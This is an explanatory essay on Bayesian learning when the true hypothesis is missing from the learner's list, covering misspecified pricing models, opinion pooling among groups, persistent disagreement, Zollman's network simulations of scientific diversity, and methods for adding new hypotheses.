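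Acting on a false belief can also prevent a learner from ever settling. Yaw Nyarko showed in 1991 that a monopolist who has ruled out the true demand for a product may keep changing its price forever. Fudenberg and colleagues derive this kind of result from a more general theorem, which they illustrate with another monopolist. Customers value the product at anything from £3 to £7, all equally likely. The monopolist overestimates the spread and is certain that the range is either £0 to £8 or £2 to £10. If it maximises expected revenue from the next customer, it charges £5 when it considers the higher range more probable and £4 when it considers the lower one more probable.

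At £5, half of the customers buy. The two hypotheses predict 3/8 and 5/8, so the monopolist is in the same position as the learner who watched a fair coin. The log odds don't drift in either direction, and eventually a run of refusals makes the lower range look more probable. The monopolist then cuts the price to £4, and three-quarters of the customers buy. The higher range predicts exactly that, while the lower range predicts a half, so the higher range comes to look more probable again. The monopolist raises the price back to £5, and the cycle repeats. It never settles on £4, even though it earns £3 per customer at that price and only £2.50 at £5.

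The price of £5 is a Berk–Nash equilibrium because it is best under one of the two closest hypotheses, but it cannot last because it is not best under the other. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that actions can settle only on what they call a uniform equilibrium, where the action remains a best choice whichever of the closest hypotheses the evidence comes to favour. Conversely, they prove that if an action is the only best choice under every belief confined to the closest hypotheses, a learner who starts with beliefs close enough to those hypotheses will probably end up taking that action forever.

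*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) studies learners that use Thompson sampling, acting on one hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior. With two hypotheses that recommend different actions, the outcome depends on which hypothesis each action's data favour. If each action produces evidence for the hypothesis that recommends it, the learner eventually settles on one of them, and which one depends on chance early in learning. If both actions produce evidence for the same hypothesis, the learner settles on that one. If each action produces evidence for the other hypothesis, the learner never settles on either.

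In another pricing example, a firm's average sales are 7.5 minus the price in pounds. The firm wrongly thinks that each extra pound reduces average sales by only half a unit, and it considers two models of demand, 6 − price/2 and 4 − price/2. The best price is £6 under the first model and £4 under the second.

| Price charged | Sales if demand is 6 − price/2 | Sales if demand is 4 − price/2 | Actual average sales |
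|---|---|---|---|
| £6 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| £4 | 4 | 2 | 3.5 |

When the firm charges £6, actual sales are closer to the prediction of the model that recommends £4, and when it charges £4, they are closer to the prediction of the model that recommends £6. The firm will therefore switch between the two prices forever. Dai and colleagues show that, in this pricing problem, a firm can switch forever only if it underestimates how sensitive customers are to price. A firm that overestimates this sensitivity eventually settles on one model.

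The number of hypotheses matters too. In *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning*, Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2021) consider a firm that makes the same kind of mistake about price sensitivity but allows a whole range of demand levels. It charges the price with the highest expected revenue. With the numbers above, it becomes certain that demand is 5 − price/2 and charges £5. It expects to sell 2.5 units at that price, and on average it does. Since it charges no other price, it sees no evidence of its mistake. The best price is £3.75, and the firm earns about 11% less than it could. The larger set of hypotheses has stopped the endless switching but left the firm permanently at the wrong price.

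### When small errors have large effects

Even a tiny error in the model can determine what a learner ends up believing. Frick and colleagues trace this to situations where the data become less informative as the learner becomes more confident.

One of their examples is a person who pays for feedback about their own ability, where more precise feedback costs more. The probability of good feedback is a base rate plus the feedback's precision times the person's ability. Suppose the base rate is 0.50, but the person thinks it is 0.49 and so takes slightly too much credit for good news. Their true ability is 0.2, and they consider only 0.2 and 0.8 possible.

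At a precision of 0.4, 58% of the feedback is good. A person who believes their ability is 0.2 expects 57%, and one who believes it is 0.8 expects 81%, so the evidence clearly favours 0.2, the true ability. But somebody who is already almost sure of their ability has little reason to pay for precise feedback. At a precision of 0.01, 50.2% of the feedback is good, while a person expects 49.2% if they believe their ability is 0.2 and 49.8% if they believe it is 0.8. The evidence now favours 0.8, so it gradually weakens a confident belief in the true ability and strengthens a confident belief in the false one.

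Frick and colleagues prove that even a slight bias of this kind leads to drastic overconfidence in the long run if precise feedback costs even slightly more than vague feedback. If it costs no more, a person whose bias is small enough still learns the truth.

People who learn from one another's choices face the same problem. Suppose they decide in turn whether to buy a new product, each relying on some private information about its safety and on the choices of earlier buyers. As the record of past choices grows more persuasive, private information influences each new choice less, so each choice reveals less. Suppose also that people slightly underestimate how willing others are to take risks. They will then mistake some of the earlier buyers' willingness to take risks for evidence that the product is safe. This error stays the same size while the real information in each choice shrinks, so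 the error eventually outweighs the information. Frick and colleagues show that everyone becomes confident in the highest level of safety under consideration, however dangerous the product is.

Social learning can also fail because people misunderstand which choices they get to see. In *Social Learning with Selective Sampling* (Zhao, 2026), each person sees a selection of earlier choices, and a missing record can be informative. If people believe that a website displays every purchase, they will treat a missing record as proof that the earlier customer decided not to buy. If the website occasionally fails to display a purchase, some of these conclusions will be wrong and will mislead later customers. Zhao proves that an error of this kind can prevent learning however small it is. The chance of a wrong choice does not shrink to zero, although people would have learned the truth under either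 display rule if they had understood it. The proof constructs particular display rules, so it doesn't show how many real rules cause this problem.

### When a close approximation is enough

Hardly any scientific model is exactly true, and many of them work well. The limit on log loss explains much of this success. If a hypothesis h has prior w, the learner's expected excess loss after n observations, compared with someone who knows the truth, is at most

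ln(1/w) + n × KL(t, h).

Suppose a coin has a bias of 0.7, and the closest hypothesis on the learner's list is 0.69, with a prior of 0.01. The first term is 4.6 nats. The KL divergence is about 0.00024 nats per toss, so the second term takes nearly 20,000 tosses to match the first. Until then, excluding the truth adds less to the learner's loss than the low prior might. The learner will also make the same decisions as someone who knows the truth, except on bets whose merits depend on whether the bias is above or below some figure between 0.69 and 0.7. By contrast, for the learner who had to choose between 1/4 and 3/4 when the bias was 0.6, the second term is already 54 nats after 1,000 tosses.

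If the list contains hypotheses arbitrarily close to the truth, the extra loss per observation from excluding the truth can shrink to zero. Shalizi's example is a sequence produced by repeatedly tossing a fair coin and writing 0 for tails and 11 for heads, so the 1s always come in blocks of even length. The learner considers only hypotheses on which the next symbol depends on the last k symbols, for some finite k. All of these are false, because when the last k symbols are all 1s, they do not show whether the current block has reached an even length. But the frequency of such runs halves with every two symbols added to k. With a suitable prior, the posterior moves towards hypotheses with longer and longer memories, and the forecasts keep improving.

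As in Schwartz's example, hypotheses that look similar can be far apart in KL divergence. Suppose the program in the number game accepts the powers of two and also 37. The hypothesis "powers of two" is wrong only about 37, but it gives that number zero probability, so its KL divergence from the truth is infinite and the first 37 the learner sees eliminates it. The learner eventually settles on "2 to 64", the smallest concept in Tenenbaum's list that contains every example, which wrongly accepts 56 numbers. With the 5% allowance for random errors used earlier, "powers of two" would have been the closest hypothesis, at 0.72 nats from the truth compared with 2.2 for "2 to 64".

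The regression experiments show that the posterior may take a long time to concentrate on even a good approximation on the list. Grünwald and van Ommen explain that this kind of failure cannot occur if the hypothesis space is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of the distributions in it. Any average of hypotheses is then also a hypothesis, so it cannot outperform the one closest to the truth. De Blasi and Walker add that a convex space has a single closest density, so the posterior cannot swing endlessly between equally good hypotheses. But convexity is a demanding condition. In the regression problem, the learner would have to allow the noise to follow any mixture of bell curves, which is impractical.

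A learner that acts also needs an approximation that is close for every action it might need to compare. The seller who produced one unit had a model that predicted the competitor's behaviour perfectly at that output but poorly at the other, and the choice between the two outputs depended on both predictions. Aislinn Bohren and Daniel Hauser showed in 2021 that small errors do not prevent successful learning as long as the data remain informative when people become confident. Approximate models are therefore easier to defend for a forecaster whose data arrive regardless of its beliefs than for a learner that chooses what to observe.

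## Does diversity of priors protect a group from error?

A learner who gives the true hypothesis a prior of zero may have a colleague who does not. If they combine their priors before they update, one member's nonzero prior can be enough for the group to learn the truth. If they don't, the same data can increase their disagreement, or a run of misleading results can lead everyone to give up on a good theory.

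Priors can be diverse in two ways. One person can spread probability over very different hypotheses, or several people can each be certain of a different one. Suppose three people play the number game, and one is certain of "even numbers", one of "powers of two" and one of "all numbers". Seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64 changes nobody's mind. But the average of their priors gives each concept a probability of 1/3, so a learner who starts from that average can consider all three, and will give "powers of two" a probability of more than 0.999 after the same four examples.

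### Averaging the priors

Suppose a group has k members, and member i's prior gives the data D a probability of Pᵢ(D). The equal mixture of their priors gives D the probability

M(D) = [P₁(D) + … + Pₖ(D)] / k.

Averaging the priors of k members with equal weight treats each member's prior as a hypothesis with a prior of 1/k. By the limit on total log loss, the mixture's loss therefore never exceeds the best member's by more than ln k, however long the data continue. That limit is 2.3 nats for ten members and 4.6 for a hundred. In the number game, averaging ten people's priors adds at most 3.3 bits of loss, roughly the evidence one more example gives for choosing between the powers of two and the even numbers.

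The group has to average its members' priors before updating. One observer of the stranger's coins gave the two-headed coin a prior of 1/3, and the other gave it zero. Their average prior is 1/6, which rises to 0.995 after ten heads in a row. Updating the mixture shifts weight towards whoever predicted better, so the first observer then has 99.7% of the weight. If the observers instead update separately and then average their posteriors equally, they get the average of 0.998 and 0, which is 0.499 and can never exceed a half. If the coin is two-headed, the group will keep giving heads a probability of about 0.75 and losing 0.29 nats on every toss, so its total loss grows without limit.

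Averaging people's priors can't give weight to a hypothesis that all of them rule out. If every player gives "multiples of ten except 50 and 70" a prior of zero, the average is also zero. A hundred people who learned from the same textbook may therefore cover no more hypotheses than one of them does.

Members of the group must also decide what to believe themselves. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, distinguish a compromise, which people use only when they act for the group, from a consensus, which they adopt as their own opinion. The second observer can accept 1/6 as a compromise, but can't reach it as a personal credence by conditionalisation, because a credence of zero stays at zero whether the observer sees heads or hears a colleague's opinion.

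### Linear and geometric pooling

The equal mixture is a form of linear pooling, in which the group's probability for an event is a weighted average of the members' probabilities. In geometric pooling with equal weights, the group multiplies its k members' probabilities for each hypothesis, takes the kth root, and rescales the results to sum to one.

If three members give a hypothesis 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the average is 0.1 but the geometric pool is 0, because any product with a zero in it is zero. Under geometric pooling, then, a single member can rule out a hypothesis for the whole group by giving it zero. The table shows what happens if the first member gives it a small positive credence instead and the other two stay at 0.1 and 0.2.

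| First member's credence | Average | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 0.000001 | 0.100 | 0.003 |
| 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.029 |
| 0.05 | 0.117 | 0.102 |

If every member has some weight, a linear pool gives a nonzero prior to every hypothesis that at least one member considers possible, while a geometric pool does so only for hypotheses that all members consider possible. The three number-game players have no geometric pool because every concept is ruled out by at least one of them, so the pooled values are all zero and can't be rescaled to sum to one.

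The main attraction of geometric pooling is that the order of pooling and updating doesn't matter, as long as everyone sees the same evidence and agrees on the likelihoods. Suppose the second observer had given the two-headed coin a prior of 1 in 1,000. The observers' odds against it are then 2 to 1 and 999 to 1, and the geometric pool is about 45 to 1 against. Ten heads multiply the odds in its favour by 1,024, so the group ends up at about 23 to 1 in favour whether the observers pool before or after the tosses.

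Linear pooling has a different kind of justification. Around 1980, János Aczél and Carl Wagner, and separately Kevin McConway, proved that when there are more than two possibilities, it is the only method that meets two conditions. The group's probability for an event must depend only on the members' probabilities for that event, and if all the members have identical opinions, the group must adopt them. The first condition lets a committee take one question at a time and prevents a chair from changing the group's probability of snow by adding hail to the agenda. But the theorem also rules out giving a sea-ice specialist more weight on sea ice than on greenhouse gases, because the resulting numbers might not be consistent probabilities. Dietrich and List conclude that fairness can justify linear pooling but the aim of using the evidence well cannot.

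In "Probabilistic Opinion Pooling", Dietrich and List recommend geometric pooling when the members' opinions rest on shared information, and multiplication when they rest on private information. Suppose two people start at even odds, and each then sees independent evidence that raises their credence to 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. Together, the evidence supports odds of 16 to 1, or a credence of about 0.94. Linear or geometric averaging would leave the group at 0.8.

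Whether the group should accept a veto also depends on private information. If the second observer assigns zero because they turned the coin over and saw a tail, the group should accept the veto, since averaging would leave some probability on a hypothesis that has been refuted. If they assign zero because they never took the hypothesis seriously, the veto spreads one person's mistake to everyone. The group can't distinguish these cases from the zero alone, so it has to ask the observer why they assigned it.

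*Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2023) gives a further argument for the geometric method. A Bayesian can treat other people's opinions as evidence and update on them. When everyone started from a common prior, geometric pooling can give the same result as this updating, while linear pooling, under standard assumptions, can do so only in trivial cases. This is a good reason to prefer geometric pooling among people who differ only in what they have seen. The argument is weaker here, because any protection from error would come from the group's members having started with different priors.

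A group can also keep a range of credences instead of settling on one number. Elkin and Pettigrew's *Opinion Pooling* discusses methods that would represent credences of 0.2 and 0.4 by the range between them. For the two observers, the range would run from 0 to 1/3 at first and from 0 to 0.998 after ten heads. The bottom stays at 0 because updating can't raise a credence of 0. The range preserves the disagreement but gives the group little help in deciding how to bet. Elkin and Pettigrew think that no one method suits every occasion. If a group mainly fears having excluded the truth, averaging the priors and then updating is the safer choice.

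### When shared evidence brings agreement

The members may not need to pool anything, because by the merging theorem the evidence will lead them to agree if each prior is absolutely continuous with respect to the other. Two people with the same countable list of hypotheses meet this condition if both give every hypothesis a positive prior, however much their numbers differ. People with different lists will also come to agree if the truth is on both.

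Suppose two learners watch a fair coin. The first allows only biases of 0.2 and 0.6, and the second only 0.4 and 0.8, with equal priors. Both exclude the true bias, 0.5, so each will converge on the nearest bias it allows. For the first learner, a head multiplies the odds of 0.6 against 0.2 by 3, and a tail halves them. Fifty heads and fifty tails therefore multiply the odds by 1.5^50, or about 640 million. The same flips make the second learner equally sure of 0.4.

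Both learners started out giving a probability of one half to the coin favouring heads. After seeing the same hundred tosses, one is practically certain that it does and the other that it doesn't, and more tosses will only make both more certain.

Pooling their priors wouldn't solve the problem. The mixture allows all four biases, but 0.4 and 0.6 are equally close to the truth, so its posterior would keep swinging between the two. If the true bias were 0.6, the mixture's posterior would converge on it, while the second learner alone would still converge on 0.4. Diversity helps this group when one of its members gives the true bias a nonzero prior.

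### Nielsen and Stewart's theorem

Neth's argument against computable approximations of Solomonoff's prior relied on a theorem about lasting disagreement. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, prove it in a form that gives the exact probability of such disagreement. Let P and Q be two learners' priors over everything they might observe. P always splits into two parts,

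P = δ × Pᵃ + (1 − δ) × Pˢ,

where δ is between 0 and 1, Pᵃ is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, and Pˢ gives probability one to some event to which Q gives probability zero. Suppose the learners share a growing body of evidence that would eventually settle every question they have opinions about, and Q gives a positive probability to every finite record that P does. Then P gives probability δ to the two learners merging, and probability 1 − δ to the total variation distance between them rising to one, its maximum.

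The idea of the proof is to imagine a coin with bias δ that decides which part of P is true. If Pᵃ is true, the ordinary merging theorem applies. If Pˢ is true, one learner is certain of an event that the other has ruled out, and conditionalisation can't change either opinion. P therefore gives probability zero to any other outcome, such as the distance between their opinions settling at 0.6 or going up and down forever.

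For the first observer of the stranger's coins, δ is 2/3, which leaves the one in three chance of growing disagreement described earlier. The second observer's prior is narrower and is absolutely continuous with respect to the first's, so δ is 1 for the second observer, who is certain that the two will come to agree. For the learners who allow different pairs of biases, δ is 0 for both. If they knew each other's priors, each could be certain before the first toss that their beliefs would never merge.

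Even people with no zeros in their priors can move apart over short periods. In an example adapted from Nielsen and Stewart, one person gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.1 and another gives it 0.9. Somebody tosses a fair coin out of sight. Both people give a probability of 0.5 to the claim that either the coin landed heads and it will rain, or the coin landed tails and it won't. When they learn that the coin landed heads, their credences in that claim become 0.1 and 0.9. In general, evidence pushes two people further apart on a claim when the one who doubts it more thinks the evidence is less likely if the claim is true than if it is false, and the other thinks the opposite. In this example, the two will agree again tomorrow, once they see whether it rains.

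Nielsen and Stewart conclude that lasting disagreement among people who have shared all their evidence doesn't show that any of them has been irrational, at least by Bayesian standards. They find it implausible that rationality also requires people's priors to be absolutely continuous with respect to one another, because nobody can say whose prior should set the standard, and in large enough spaces no single prior has all the others absolutely continuous with respect to it. The condition is also a strange measure of closeness, since credences of 0 and 0.000001 in the same event violate it but credences of 0.01 and 0.99 need not.

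That answer is convincing when zeros are unavoidable, as they are for exact biases on a continuum, but less so when the rival hypotheses could fit on one short list. The second observer of the coins could easily have given the two-headed coin a small prior, and the theorem doesn't justify giving it zero. It shows only that following the rules of probability and conditionalisation would not reveal the mistake.

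Other models produce disagreement without excluding any hypothesis. In *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation* (Suen, 2025), people see the same public signals, but disagreement about how biased those signals are is enough to polarise them. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) shows that public information can push Bayesians towards opposite extremes on every dimension of an issue at once.

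Saving memory can have the same effect. *Dimensionality and Disagreement* (Loh and Phelan, 2017) models a learner who plays two slot machines together and sees only the total number of wins. Each machine may be good or bad. A total of one win is ambiguous, and a learner who already favours the first machine will mostly credit it with the win. Suppose good machines win 80% of the time and bad ones 20%, only one machine is good, and the learner starts with a probability of 0.6 that the first machine is good and 0.4 that the second is. A full Bayesian, who keeps a probability for every combination, would end up at about 0.69 for the first machine, because the totals don't distinguish which of the two is good. Learners who store only a separate probability for each machine can repeatedly treat ambiguous totals as new evidence for the machine they already favour, until they are certain. Two such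 learners with opposite initial leanings can then disagree forever, although neither gave any combination a prior of zero.

Real polarisation may still be irrational. Dorst points out in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that people's political beliefs often move in a predictable direction. Bayesian credences are martingales, meaning that the credence a Bayesian expects to have later equals their current one, so they can't foresee a drift in their own opinions. Standard Bayesian models can therefore explain long-lasting disagreement, but not shifts that people could predict in their own beliefs.

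### Diversity that lasts long enough

Unlike people watching coin tosses, scientists choose which theories to test, so once everyone abandons a theory, nobody collects more data on it. The philosopher Kevin Zollman's main example is research on peptic ulcers. In 1954, a study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The study had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea about thirty years later, and eventually won a Nobel Prize for it.

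Zollman simulated this kind of mistake in 2007 and 2010. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes the first model as a group of doctors choosing between two drugs. The old drug is known to work half the time. The new one works with probability 0.501, but the doctors know only that the figure is either 0.501 or 0.499. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever drug they think is better, then updates by Bayes's rule on their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. Using the old drug teaches them nothing about the new one, so if they all come to prefer the old drug, they stop testing the new one and never correct their mistake.

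Doctors can easily abandon the new drug even though it is better, because it still cures fewer than 500 patients out of 1,000 in about 46% of rounds. When every doctor sees every result, a run of such rounds can lead them all to abandon it at once. When each doctor hears from only two neighbours in a ring, bad results spread slowly, and somebody is more likely to keep testing the new drug. Zollman found that the ring took longer to agree than the fully connected group but was more likely to agree on the better drug.

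In the 2010 version, the scientists were uncertain about both methods, whose true success rates were 0.5 and 0.499. Each scientist's prior for a method had two parameters, which act like counts of imagined past successes and failures. Zollman first drew these at random between 0 and 4, so that a single round of 1,000 trials would outweigh them. A run counted as a success if every scientist had identified the better method after 10,000 rounds. The ring again did best and the fully connected group worst. Across all possible networks of up to six scientists, those with more connections did worse on average.

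Zollman then made the scientists more stubborn by raising the upper limit on the parameters. With a limit of 1,000, the ranking was much the same. At around 3,000, the ring and the fully connected group did about equally well. With still more extreme priors, the order reversed, and the fully connected group did by far the best. Its members no longer abandoned a method after a few bad rounds, and they received enough data to change their minds eventually. In the ring, stubborn scientists received too little evidence to change their minds, and many groups were still divided when the simulation stopped.

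Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity, meaning differences that last long enough for a good theory to get a fair test and then disappear. Either stubbornness or sparse communication can provide it, but together they make the differences last too long. Even the most stubborn scientists in his simulations gave a positive prior density to every success rate between 0 and 1, so enough data could always persuade them. Scientists who gave the better method no chance of being better would never change their minds, so the diversity would be permanent.

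### How far the simulations generalise

The benefit of sparse communication depends on how hard the problem is. Rosenstock and colleagues reran the 2007 model at least 10,000 times for each of many settings. With ten doctors and 1,000 patients each per round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new drug's success rate was 0.51, and it vanished from 0.525 upwards. Larger groups also benefited less from sparse communication. With 100 doctors and the original rate of 0.501, the ring found the better drug in 100% of runs and the fully connected group in 99.12%. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group, so few patients would benefit from using the ring.

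The ring's advantage grew when the doctors treated fewer patients per round, since small batches give misleading results more often. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the ring do worse than the fully connected group in this model. More communication helps in some other models. When scientists sometimes try the method they think is worse, for example, connected groups can do better, because individual experimentation keeps both methods in use.

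The need for transient diversity held up in all the models that Rosenstock and colleagues discuss, but they doubt that hiding results is a good way to get it. Scientists could instead test both theories for longer, or require more data before they reject one, and still use everything their colleagues find.

Zollman (2025) also takes a more qualified view now, saying in *Beliefs and Social Networks* that diversity has little value in easy problems because people are likely to solve those on their own. There is some experimental evidence that it helps with hard problems. In several laboratory studies, groups searching for the best of many options sometimes did better when members saw less of one another's results. But those experiments varied communication rather than priors, so they support the idea of transient diversity more than they support stubbornness as a way to produce it.

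*How should we promote transient diversity in science?* warns that the mechanisms that create diversity can also do harm when they stop a community from agreeing quickly on a successful theory. Zollman notes that exploration is a public good, because whoever tests the less promising theory bears the burden while everyone shares the benefit. Scientists who each do what looks best to them may therefore explore too little, even if they all give the neglected theory a positive prior.

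## How can a learner take in a hypothesis it left out?

A food inspector tests dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. In a careful kitchen each dish has a 1% chance of infection, and in a careless one the chance is 20%. The inspector starts at even odds, and all five dishes test positive. That result has a likelihood of 10^−10 for a careful kitchen and 0.00032 for a careless one, so by Bayes's rule the inspector should be practically certain that the kitchen is careless. But five infected dishes would be very unlikely even in a careless kitchen. The inspector now thinks of a third possibility, that the test strips are contaminated and turn positive whatever they touch.

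Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) use this example in *New Theory about Old Evidence* to introduce what philosophers call the problem of new theories. Contaminated strips explain the results far better than a careless kitchen does, but the inspector never gave them a prior, and conditionalisation can't supply one. The inspector needs a further rule to set how much probability the new hypothesis gets and which existing hypotheses' probabilities are reduced to make room for it.

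### The catch-all hypothesis

One approach is to leave room for unstated hypotheses beforehand. In 1970 the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony proposed that scientists consider the "seriously proposed" hypotheses plus a catch-all hypothesis that none of them is true. Sterkenburg and de Heide find the same idea in remarks by the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1962. Shimony suggested giving the catch-all no numerical prior, whereas the philosopher John Earman described it as a reserve of probability for theories that nobody has thought of yet. When somebody proposes a new hypothesis, it gets part of that reserve, a step Earman called "shaving off". In a medical example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a doctor's catch-all is that some unknown disease is causing the symptoms. When researchers discover a new disease, it becomes a separate hypothesis, and the catch-all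 then covers only the diseases that are still unknown.

Shimony added that every seriously proposed hypothesis should get a prior high enough that the planned observations could lead to it being preferred to its rivals. According to Shimony, the philosopher Paul Teller accepted this condition but objected that "seriously proposed" was too vague to show how restrictive the condition is.

Reserving a tenth of the prior probability for hypotheses not yet listed cuts the prior of each listed hypothesis by a tenth, which raises the upper bound on the learner's total log loss by only about 0.1 nats.

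The learner has trouble updating the catch-all because it has no definite likelihood. Unlike "the kitchen is careless", "something else is going on" doesn't imply a probability for five positive tests. Suppose the inspector had reserved 0.1 for the catch-all. Its posterior is 0.18 if the unlisted explanations make five positives exactly as probable as a careless kitchen does, 0.96 if they make each test equally likely to be positive or negative, and 0.999 if they make five positives certain. The catch-all gives the inspector no reason to prefer any of these figures.

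Gelman and Shalizi (2010) argue in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that adding "none of the above" to the list of hypotheses is not a small technical fix. Even if someone could calculate its likelihood, including it would generally change the other hypotheses' posterior probabilities substantially.

### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn follow Shimony in using a catch-all without putting numbers on it. Their approach, which they call open-minded Bayesianism, has two main versions.

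In the vocal version, the learner writes a symbol τ for the catch-all's prior and x for its likelihood, and carries both through every calculation. The posterior of the careless kitchen is then

(1 − τ) × 0.5 × 0.00032 / [(1 − τ) × (0.5 × 0.00032 + 0.5 × 10^−10) + τ × x]

which nobody can evaluate. But the unknown parts cancel when the learner compares two listed hypotheses, so a careless kitchen is still 3.2 million times as probable as a careful one. When the inspector thinks of contaminated strips, that hypothesis takes its prior from τ, and its likelihood is a definite 1. If all three listed hypotheses have equal priors, contaminated strips come out 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. An inspector who would have given them a prior of only 1 in 1,000 should still favour them by about 6 to 1.

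In the silent version, the learner leaves the catch-all out of the calculations, and every probability is conditional on the truth being on the list. To add a hypothesis, the learner picks a posterior for it directly and scales down all the others by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay the same.

Wenmackers and Romeijn worry that the silent version gives the learner too much freedom. The inspector could choose any posterior for contaminated strips, even one that ignores the five positive tests. They recommend a hybrid in which the learner stays silent as long as the list is fixed. When the learner adds a hypothesis, it gives that hypothesis a prior out of the catch-all's share, as though it had been on the list from the start, and calculates its posterior from the old evidence.

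The drawback is that the probabilities are conditional on the list containing the truth. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this. Sterkenburg and de Heide add that statisticians already work this way, since they calculate probabilities within a model without claiming that the model is true. The limitation matters more to an inspector who has to decide today whether to close the restaurant, because that decision depends on how probable it is that the true explanation is missing from the list.

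Earman had a different worry about shaving off. If each new theory takes its prior from the probability that earlier ones left in reserve, later theories will start with less and less, until a new theory hardly has a chance. Wenmackers and Romeijn reply that the reserve can't run low if it never had a definite size. But Sterkenburg and de Heide show that a learner needs a limit on how much probability new theories can take, and a reserve of no definite size doesn't set one.

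### How newcomers can displace the truth

If someone proposes the true hypothesis and the learner adds it with a positive prior, the learner's forecasts will converge to the true probabilities as long as the additions eventually stop, because from then on it is an ordinary Bayesian learner with the truth on its list. But the learner isn't told when it can stop adding hypotheses, and Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that every version of open-minded Bayesianism can fail to converge if new ones keep arriving forever.

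The silent version fails easily. For example, a learner is nearly sure, correctly, that a coin lands heads 90% of the time. From time to time someone proposes that the next toss is certain to be tails, and the learner gives each such proposal a posterior of 0.2, which raises its forecast for tails from 0.1 to about 0.28. Heads on that toss refutes the proposal, but someone later makes another, so the forecasts never settle.

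One might expect the hybrid version to resist, since newcomers share a limited reserve. Suppose a coin is fair, and the learner gives that hypothesis a prior of 1/2 and keeps the other 1/2 in reserve. The first newcomer gets half of the reserve, the next gets half of what remains, and so on. Each newcomer fits all the past tosses perfectly because its proposer has seen them, gives one side a probability of 0.9 on the next toss, and gives each side a probability of 1/2 after that.

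The learner adds the first new hypothesis after 11 tosses, with a prior of 1/4. Its likelihood on those tosses is 1, while the true hypothesis's is 1/2,048. The new hypothesis therefore gets a posterior of 0.999, and the learner forecasts the next toss at about 0.9 instead of 0.5. From then on, the new hypothesis loses likelihood at every toss, just as the true one does, so it doesn't keep its lead over hypotheses added later. If the learner adds the second after 12 more tosses, the third after another 13, and so on, each one starts with more than 99% of the posterior, even though the priors keep shrinking. The learner then goes on forecasting 0.9 for a fair coin forever.

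The true hypothesis always has a prior of at least 1/2. If the list of hypotheses were fixed, that prior would limit the learner's total excess loss to 0.69 nats. Here the learner keeps making bad forecasts forever, and each one adds 0.51 nats on average.

The limit doesn't apply because the learner gives new hypotheses credit for predicting tosses that happened before they were proposed. Before the first toss, there were 2,048 possible hypotheses of the form "the first 11 tosses will go exactly like this". If the learner had listed them all and split the prior of 1/4 evenly among them, the correct one would have started with about 1 in 8,000. When that hypothesis is proposed only after the tosses, it gets the whole 1/4. Latecomers therefore have far too much probability in this example, although Earman feared they would have too little.

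### Making newcomers start from now

Sterkenburg and de Heide's repair keeps the limited reserve but changes how the learner scores a new hypothesis on past data. The learner sets the hypothesis's likelihood on all those data equal to the probability that the learner's own forecasts gave them. The hypothesis therefore enters with a posterior equal to its prior, regardless of how well it fits the earlier data. They borrowed this method from research on combining the forecasts of many experts, some of whom join late.

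In the example with the fair coin, the first newcomer now enters with a posterior of 1/3 (its 1/4 divided by the list's total of 3/4) and moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.63. The tenth enters with 1/2,047 and moves it by 0.0002. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that once the truth is on the list, this learner's forecasts for the next observation converge to the true probabilities with probability one. The theorem holds for any scheme for proposing hypotheses, including one that tailors them to the data, as long as the scheme determines what would happen after every possible record. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the learner's beliefs about the whole future converge too.

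The repair stops the inspector from counting the five positive tests in favour of contaminated strips, which Wenmackers and Romeijn wanted to allow. With equal priors, contamination has a probability of 1/3 and the careless kitchen keeps nearly all of the other 2/3. The inspector has to test more dishes with the suspect strips. Each further positive multiplies the odds in favour of contamination by five, so after two they reach 12.5 to 1.

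Ordering two extra dishes is a small burden, but it isn't always necessary. Adding any finite number of hypotheses can't prevent convergence. Contaminated strips are also an obvious explanation that the inspector could have listed before ordering, so nobody had to search through thousands of hypotheses to find one that fitted. The case for ignoring old evidence is strongest when the supply of hypotheses is unlimited and somebody has picked them because they fit that evidence.

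### Noticing that something is missing

Both methods assume that the learner already has a new hypothesis, and neither includes a way to decide when to look for one. The posterior is a poor guide to when to look. For example, the learner that allowed a coin only the biases 1/4 and 3/4 became almost certain of 3/4, even though the true bias was 0.6.

Gelman and Shalizi recommend posterior predictive checks, which can reveal a flaw in a model without comparing it to a rival hypothesis. The statistician fits the model, uses it to simulate many datasets of the same size as the real one, and asks whether the real data resemble the simulated ones in some chosen respect. Lindley's scientist, who allowed a coin any bias but assumed independent tosses, could have run this check on the strictly alternating sequence. In 100 digits, the fitted model typically produces about 49 changes from one digit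 to the next, and rarely more than 65. The real sequence has 99, which points to the independence assumption as the one that failed.

In their work on American elections, Gelman and his colleagues began with a model in which each state had its own level of support for the Republicans but income had the same effect everywhere. They plotted the survey responses for each income group against the fitted curves, state by state, and saw that the curves didn't fit. So they let the effect of income vary between states, and found that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election, when they wanted estimates for separate ethnic groups, the larger model also failed, so they extended it again. They never calculated the probability that any of these models was true.

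On this view, a statistician uses Bayes's rule within a model and decides separately whether to keep the model. Gelman and Shalizi point out that physicists in 1900 could see that Newtonian physics was in serious trouble before anyone had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it.

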